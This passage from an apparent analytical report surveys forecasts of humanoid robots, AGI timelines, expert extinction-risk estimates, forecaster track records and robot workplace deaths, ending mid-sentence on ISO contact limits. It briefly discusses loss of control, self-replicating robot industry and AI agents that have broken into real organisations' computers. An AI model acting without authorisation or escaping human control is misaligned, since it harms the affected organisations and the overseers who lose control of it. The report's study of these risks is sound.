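The 74% forecast comes from the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*. The price requirement is easy to meet, because the Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500. A robot could learn new tasks from video but still do them too slowly or unreliably to replace a worker.

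Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* is a harder test of dexterity. When Rivière and Denain reviewed the field in February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole job. Robots had plugged in cables where the sockets were easy to reach, but not inside a cramped case. The forecast of 2030 would require rapid progress, and 19 forecasters are too few to give it much weight.

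Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a date for AGI that, like most AGI forecasts, excludes physical work. The institute surveys its panel about robotics separately. The panel has also considered a "slow progress" scenario for the end of 2030, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A critique, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, puts the chance of AI reaching that scenario's capabilities by then at well under one in 1,000. People who disagree this much about the slow scenario are unlikely to agree on when robots will be able to do most physical work.

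The banks' figures need the most caution, because investment banks benefit from excitement about an industry. They profit when clients trade shares or raise money for new companies. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. That is a little below the range that Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach after a surge in demand. The bank reasons that populations are ageing and robots are getting cheaper, with the parts for a Chinese humanoid falling from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. But a shortage of carers would only increase demand for robot carers, and doesn't show that the robots will be able to do the work.

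Interact Analysis also has a stake, because it sells market reports to the robot industry, but its forecast is much more cautious. It expects robot shipments for real-world use to exceed 700,000 in 2035.

### When androids might outnumber people

Academic forecasts can reuse the banks' projections and so look more independent than they are. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models the number of working humanoid robots in the world. It sets its curve to start at an estimated 10,000 robots in 2025 and to pass through Morgan Stanley's projection of one billion in 2050. It bases the timing of growth between those years on the bank's scenario for the United States, which rises from 40,000 robots in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050, scaled up to reach one billion.

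Their growth equation is:

da/dt = (q + r × a) × exp(K × a^γ)

Here a is the number of robots in billions and t is time in years. The term q is a steady supply of about 10,500 robots a year. The term r, at 0.646, makes output grow with the number of robots in use, as factories and suppliers expand. Because K is negative (−1.886), the exponential slows growth more and more as robots multiply, and γ (0.594) sets how gradually this slowing increases. The number of robots grows by more than half each year in the early 2030s, but by only about 10% a year in 2050.

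If the same equation held after 2050, people would still outnumber robots in 2100, by about 10.2 billion to 3.96 billion. By then the number of robots would be growing by less than 1% a year, so they would need centuries more to catch up.

That answer depends heavily on the borrowed billion. The next table scales the whole curve up or down to fit other endpoints. Its last column uses a simpler formula from the same paper, which assumes steady growth after 2050:

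growth rate = ln(people in 2100 / robots in 2050) / 50

| Robots in 2050 | Robots in 2100 on the scaled curve | Steady yearly growth needed to match people by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.2 billion | 7.1% |
| 1 billion | 4.0 billion | 4.6% |
| 2 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.3% |
| 3 billion | 11.9 billion | 2.4% |

The answer for this century changes from no to yes at an endpoint of about 2.6 billion. If the number of robots grew by a steady 4.6% a year, it would match the number of people in about 2085 starting from 2 billion robots in 2050, or in about 2126 starting from 300 million.

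In Zaccone and colleagues' own sensitivity test, the endpoint mattered much less than how long each robot lasts. But the test measured how fast robots would have to build other robots to match people by 2100, not how the date would change, and its endpoints ranged only from 300 million to 2 billion.

The curve already looks high for the 2030s. It adds about 7 million robots in 2035, ten times Interact Analysis's minimum figure for shipments for real-world use that year. The curve's starting figure looks low, since manufacturers made more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025 alone, but raising it would change the curve little because the curve must still reach a billion.

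Zaccone and colleagues call their result a conditional scenario and warn that robots would not necessarily dominate people if they outnumbered them. A close fit between their curve and Morgan Stanley's points shows only that the equation can reproduce the bank's scenario.

### Brooks's case for slow adoption

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks even the modest forecasts underestimate how long adoption takes. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse a laboratory result with a product, and a product with a changed economy. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies such as home electricity and container shipping needed more than 50 years of large-scale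 use to reshape the world economy.

His main example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars, and its staff still had to help them remotely.

Brooks has published predictions with specific dates since 2018. He predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would not arrive before 2028. He now expects them much later, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. He also says no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter.

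His record is less impressive than it may seem, because many of his predictions say only that something won't happen before a certain year. Such a prediction counts as correct even if the technology arrives decades after that year. He also grades his own predictions, and one of his companies sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. But his views on home robots deserve weight, because another of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

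Wartime production is the best counterexample to Brooks's timescales. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. During the war in Ukraine, production of small piloted drones began in workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to over 2 million a year. Hardware can spread quickly when buyers are desperate and the product already works. Humanoid robots don't yet meet the second condition, so these cases don't show that Brooks is wrong about the next few years.

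### Robots that build robots

Brooks's examples all come from economies that people ran. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describe how that could change in an "industrial explosion". Superhuman AI would first design better robots and direct human workers and existing machines more efficiently. Once robots could do the physical work too, they would build factories and more robots, which would build still more, extending recursive self-improvement from software to industry.

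Zaccone and colleagues give a condition for this kind of growth, although they don't claim that robots will meet it:

(b / d) × exp(K × a) > 1

Here b is the number of new robots each robot produces in a year, and d is the share of robots that wear out each year. K now measures whether each robot becomes more or less productive as robots multiply. If K is zero, the condition requires a robot to produce more than one replacement during its life. The table assumes that robots last ten years on average.

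| New robots per robot per year | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The population halves every 14 years |
| 0.10 | The population stays the same |
| 0.13 | The population doubles every 23 years |
| 0.50 | The population doubles every 21 months |
| 1.00 | The population doubles every 9 months |

Growing from one million robots to 10 billion takes about 13 doublings. This would take about ten years if the number doubled every nine months, and about three centuries if it doubled every 23 years. An industrial explosion therefore requires robots that can build more robots quickly.

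For the fast rows to apply, robots would have to do nearly every step of production. A robot that tightens screws in a robot factory hasn't replaced itself if people still mine the copper and make the chips. If each robot used 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, a billion of them would use about 3,650 terawatt-hours a year, more than seven times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Governments would also have to permit the mines and power stations, or be unable to stop them.

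People who expect an industrial explosion also have to assume that superhuman AI could overcome the shortage of physical data. It might build much better simulators or learn a task from a few examples, as people often do. It would still need some physical trials, because simulators have to be checked against real objects, but it could run many at once.

Brooks has to assume that greater intelligence would not greatly shorten the slow steps. This is plausible for winning customers' trust and collecting safety records, but less so for engineering and for research, which accounts for the first 10 to 20 years of his timetable. If AI did a decade of robotics research in a year, his historical averages would be a poor guide to how long the research stage would take.

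Denain and Rivière exclude robot-built robots and superintelligent management from their estimates, but they expect robots to speed up production only after the first few waves. Until then, even a superhuman AI would have to work with existing factories, gearboxes and people. If it arrived in 2028, factories would be making perhaps 200,000 humanoids a year, so it could be a better strategist than any government and still depend on people for almost all physical work.

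## What experts, forecasters and insiders say about the date and the odds of disaster

Dates estimated from trend lines and factory counts are convincing only if you accept the assumptions behind them. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's overall judgment, which can allow for anything a model leaves out, such as politics or plain doubt. Many also collect estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

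### AI researchers and the effect of wording

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as planning and research, so this forecast covers both physical and strategic capability, unlike most forecasts of AGI. Respondents judged when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone would use them.

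Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

A similar question, which 774 respondents answered, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The average probability reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. The two dates should have been close, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation.

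Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task". People answering the tasks question also had to assume no major disruption to science, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

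The estimates also depended on the format of the answers. People who named the year when machines would have a 50% chance of being better than humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for particular years implied that it was 34 years away.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The last row of the table comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the repeat survey.

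| Survey | People in the analysis | 50% chance that machines are better at every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the two dates still differed by 56 years depending on the wording. But both dates moved earlier in each of the last two surveys, and the wording can't explain that because it hardly changed. The direction of movement is therefore better evidence than either date. The latest answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect the AI agents of 2026.

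Researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't expect superintelligence to come soon after AI that beats humans at every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts show a much faster transition.

In the survey's main question about danger, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. In December 2024, 51% did, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance.

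Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the later respondents put the odds of disaster at 1% or less. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since most respondents thought the danger was too large to ignore, but there was deep disagreement that the median of 10% doesn't show.

The main question also combined two outcomes and set no deadline. Someone who expects people to survive but lose all influence to AI in 2300 could truthfully answer 90%. The 10% median is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, or of the risk in the next decade.

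More of the researchers worried about other dangers. In the later edition, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but Portfolio points out that a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday problems. The respondents were also split on the pace of AI progress, as 34% would have felt most optimistic if it were faster and 34% if it were slower.

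### From a conditional date to an overall one

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a later date for a target that should be easier to reach. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about an AGI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

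The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. AI Impacts' respondents had given an earlier date, 2042, for a harder target: machines that can do physical work too. Who answered and how the questioners combined the answers evidently mattered more than the difficulty of the target.

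It is tempting to shorten the experts' answer to "AGI by 2050", but 2050 is a conditional date. The overall probability is:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, if it arrives before 2100)

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. On a straight line between them, the date is:

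2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The result is approximate, partly because nobody knows whether the probability rises in a straight line. Multiplying group medians adds another error. Suppose three panelists give chances of 100%, 80% and 60% that AGI will arrive before 2100, and chances of 50%, 90% and 40% that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances for 2050 are 50%, 72% and 24%, so the true median is 50%. Calculating the exact figure would require each person's answers.

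The panelists were forecasting the chance that more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists, which is slightly different from the chance that it will exist. Asking about agreement gives the forecast a clear test, which most AGI forecasts lack, but the panel could agree years after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with an earlier question about AI scenarios. After critics pointed out that the question measured what panelists expected one another to say, the institute corrected its description of the results, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

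The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, which its medians don't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

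### Metaculus and its lower bars

Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. In late July 2026, their median was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so most of the shift came before 2026.

These dates conflict less with the surveys than they appear to. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains what each question requires. For the 2028 date, an AI system must pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. For the 2032 date, it must answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person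 by conversation.

A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a company or repair a sink. The harder question is one of the few AGI forecasts that includes any physical skill, but the task is only to assemble a Lego set with printed instructions. Even if the 2032 date is right, machines that are better than people at everything could therefore come much later.

### What prominent people have predicted

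Elon Musk gave some of the earliest dates at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said the world might have "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* runs his next two sentences together, but he apparently meant that this would happen by 2027 at the latest, and that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. He didn't say how to test whether AI is "smarter", and his earliest date is nearly impossible to refute because he only said it "might" happen by then.

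Musk also predicted that robots would outnumber people and said he expected to sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. His companies develop both AI and robots, so he benefits if investors believe him.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 social media post that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He warned that humanity could lose control of an AI "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", Common Dreams reports. Wang gave no date or probability, and nobody knows how to measure a thousandfold difference in intelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask governments to intervene.

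Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC Newsnight in September that it would not be unreasonable to put the odds of AI wiping out everyone in the next ten years at 10%. But he has also said on CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Common Dreams reports his estimate as 10% to 20% but mentions no deadline, so that range isn't directly comparable to his ten-year figure.

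Hinton spoke the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, a figure also reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger added that present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

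The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He gave no percentage, and a reader could take "meaningful" to mean anything from 1% to 30%. Loss of control is a broader outcome than extinction, because people could survive it.

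Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, at 10% to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is nearly certain that everyone would die if someone built superhuman AI with present methods. He campaigns to stop anyone from building it, so his overall estimate could be lower.

Among the sceptics, the computer scientist Yann LeCun says large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. The same month, Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Neither view rules out superhuman AI, because LeCun is objecting to a method and Marcus to calling one system AGI.

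Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. His date is well before the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050. People often quote him as a sceptic, but he seems sceptical only compared with Musk and the AI companies. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein is much more sceptical. She told her followers that there is no risk of superintelligence coming, and she sees the danger in the people who control the technology.

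### Extinction, mass death and expensive accidents

Estimates of danger are hard to compare unless they are for the same outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the institute asked participants separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

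Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk in general gave 4.75%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of people, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%, each at least four times the group's estimate for extinction.

The institute asked its newer panel about such catastrophes in May and June 2026. The overall estimates below come from *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The conditional estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

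| Chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Rapid" progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, while "slow" progress means that it is still only a capable assistant. The experts think the arrival of broadly superhuman AI would make a catastrophe this century about five times as likely. Forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt.

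The experts' estimate for 2100 is lower than the one AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has advanced greatly since then. The two exercises questioned different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

When comparing these estimates, the deadline matters as much as the outcome. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, as Hinton's figure suggests for the next one, it would be about 54% by 2100. The panel experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 is for a less extreme outcome and, spread evenly, comes to only about 0.7% per decade. Hinton and Hubinger may well expect the danger to peak soon, which would make their figure for the century much lower than 54%, but they would still be far more worried than the median expert.

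Smaller disasters look much more likely. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups see a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

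The MIT AI Risk Initiative reached a similar figure. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the initiative's panel of more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses in the next five years unless developers introduce more safeguards. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that such odds would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

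News reports called this outcome a catastrophe, but it could happen without killing anyone. For example, a cyberattack that stopped payments across a continent might cost $100 billion. Readers who see "10% chance of catastrophe" beside Hinton's 10% could easily think both figures refer to the same danger.

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
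| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| MIT panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Hinton | All humans die | A decade | 10% |
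| Hubinger | All humans die | A decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Catastrophe for civilisation | None | 10% to 25% |

People disagree widely about the odds even when they consider the same clearly defined event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put it at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

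### How accurate the forecasters have been

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

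The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Their errors therefore weren't simply due to too much caution about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

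Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their record on short-range questions therefore gives no reason to trust one group over the other in their dispute over extinction.

The AI researchers' record is mixed too. Alexander checked their 2016 predictions after the release of ChatGPT and found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. Respondents to the 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they had predicted and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range that respondents had been 90% sure of, and some had happened before the survey. Respondents expected AI to play poker at the level of a World Series winner by 2027, but a program had reached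 that level in 2019.

Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, and repeat it whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had always given the same number of years.

The forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task no longer follows that pattern. Researchers expected this in 45 years when asked in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024, a drop of 27 years in about eight. They may still be reacting too slowly, because people who expect to keep moving a date in the same direction should make the whole change now.

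The same surveys had mixed success in predicting physical milestones. In 2016 the researchers expected a two-legged robot to beat the best human runners over 5 kilometres by 2026, but by 2022 they had moved the date to 2032. At its average pace in its record 2026 half-marathon, Lightning would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance, so the 2016 forecast was right to the year. The 2016 group also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in 2026 robots were still learning to do it in unfamiliar homes.

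The newer panel soon had the same problem with its forecast for AI agents. In its April and May survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened before the survey closed.

A longer-term forecast may also have been too slow. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, six of them unsolved at the time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help. No one had verified it when Common Dreams reported the claim. If the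 proof holds, it came 14 years before the forecast's end date.

Metaculus has the most extensive record. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared its predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus clearly beat the formula, by an average of 1.25 points on the scoring scale he used and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Its users therefore know something about AI's future, but less than they know about other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder.

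This evidence suggests that recent forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, at least in software, but it has a limited effect on the odds of disaster. The panel's experts gave answers which imply that their estimate for 2100 would rise from 5% to about 10% if they became sure of rapid progress. Someone who thinks the true figure is 50% must also believe the experts are wrong about what rapid progress would do.

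Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking accuracy among the field's main weaknesses. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to an event that has never happened. If people could live through this century 100 times, a 3% chance of extinction would produce about three extinctions, and a 0.38% chance would probably produce none. Because the century happens only once, either survival or extinction would be consistent with both estimates, and nobody could check the forecasts after an extinction.

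### Who answers and what they gain

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, but selection explains only part of the difference, because the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and AI had advanced since the survey.

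The researcher surveys could have a similar bias in either direction. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that doesn't rule out bias, because people of the same age and seniority may hold opposite views on extinction. AI Impacts also thinks its 2024 sample included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it used to find researchers.

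Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems. But they also chose to work at companies that aim to build AGI, and people who thought AGI was decades away would have had less reason to join.

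The same applies to specialists in existential risk, who gave the highest odds of extinction in the 2022 tournament. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to make a career of studying that risk. Their estimates may be high because of what they have learned, or may already have been high when they entered the field.

Money and reputation also distort the evidence. Predictions of imminent superintelligence help a company raise money, and a warning that its product could kill everyone implies that the product is extremely powerful. Coxon insisted that his former colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger's statement supports him, because Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. That is good evidence that Hubinger is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

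Forecasters who give low odds of extinction have a different advantage, because they will look sensible if humanity survives and nobody will be left to criticize them if it doesn't. Their reputations could still suffer if they underestimate lesser catastrophes, so their forecasts of those are probably more careful.

Low odds of disaster may also reflect an expectation that people will act in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that it makes no sense to cite low odds as a reason not to regulate AI, because the forecasters may have been counting on regulation.

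## Harm on record: injuries from robots and unauthorised acts by AI agents

Robots and AI agents have already done harm, though none on the scale of the AI catastrophes that experts give odds for. Investigators can trace who suffered and why. Industrial robots have killed dozens of workers in accidents, and AI agents have broken into the computers of real organisations, so far with limited damage.

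### Deaths and injuries in factories

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths using the official census of fatal injuries at work. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body. In 78% of the cases a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths.

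NIOSH had earlier counted more deaths over a shorter period, 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The two counts probably use different definitions of a robot-related death. The earlier count averages 2.5 deaths a year and the later one 1.6, in a country where roughly 5,000 people die at work each year.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the first publicly documented American case. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 death that is apparently the same case. A man with 15 years' experience in die-casting was working with a hydraulic robot that carried metal parts from one machine to the next. The back of the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had taken a one-week course on robots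 three weeks earlier.

A robot can kill someone this way without being intelligent. Most industrial robots can't detect what is around them, as Murashov and colleagues point out, so the safety of workers near them depends on fences, locks and procedures. Maintenance is dangerous because it brings people inside the fence.

Injuries are more common than deaths, but the records contain less detail about them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed severe injury reports to OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. It recommends guards, sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to limit finger amputations. It also recommends more detailed reports, because brief descriptions make causes hard to establish. Stationary robots often injure people by pinching or pinning them, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.

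These figures are a poor guide to what humanoids might do. They cover workers near heavy machines, most of which were bolted to the floor, and the death counts end years before companies began building humanoids in large numbers. They don't include the hours people spent near robots, so nobody can calculate a risk per hour from them. They also leave out the injuries robots prevented by taking over dangerous jobs. Dawn Castillo, who directed NIOSH's safety research, said in 2017 that she expected deaths to rise as robots multiplied and began to share space with people.

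### Force limits, speed and falls

A robot that works beside people can't be fenced off, so it has to be safe to touch. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for robot arms that share a workspace with people, in ISO/TS 15066, and it later added them to its main standard for industrial robots. The limits differ by body part and are set near the point where contact starts to hurt, well below the level that causes serious injury.

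The force limit is 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface and 280 newtons for a brief blow to the hand. The KAIST arm's shoulder, at 287 newtons, could exceed both. A separate limit applies to pressure, because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A force of 140 newtons produces 14 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 560 through an edge of a quarter of a square centimetre.

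ISO's document also gives a way to turn a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μ × k), where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. m₁ is the mass of the body part, and m₂ is the mass of the moving part of the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m₁ is 40 kg. If a 75 kg humanoid walked straight into someone, m₂ would be its whole mass, and the speed limit would be about 0.35 metres per second, whereas people typically walk at about 1.4 metres per second.

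This is a rough estimate, because ISO wrote the formula for robot arms, and soft padding would raise the limit. But it suggests that a hard-bodied humanoid as heavy as a man could hurt people at walking pace.

Speed matters so much because kinetic energy grows with its square:

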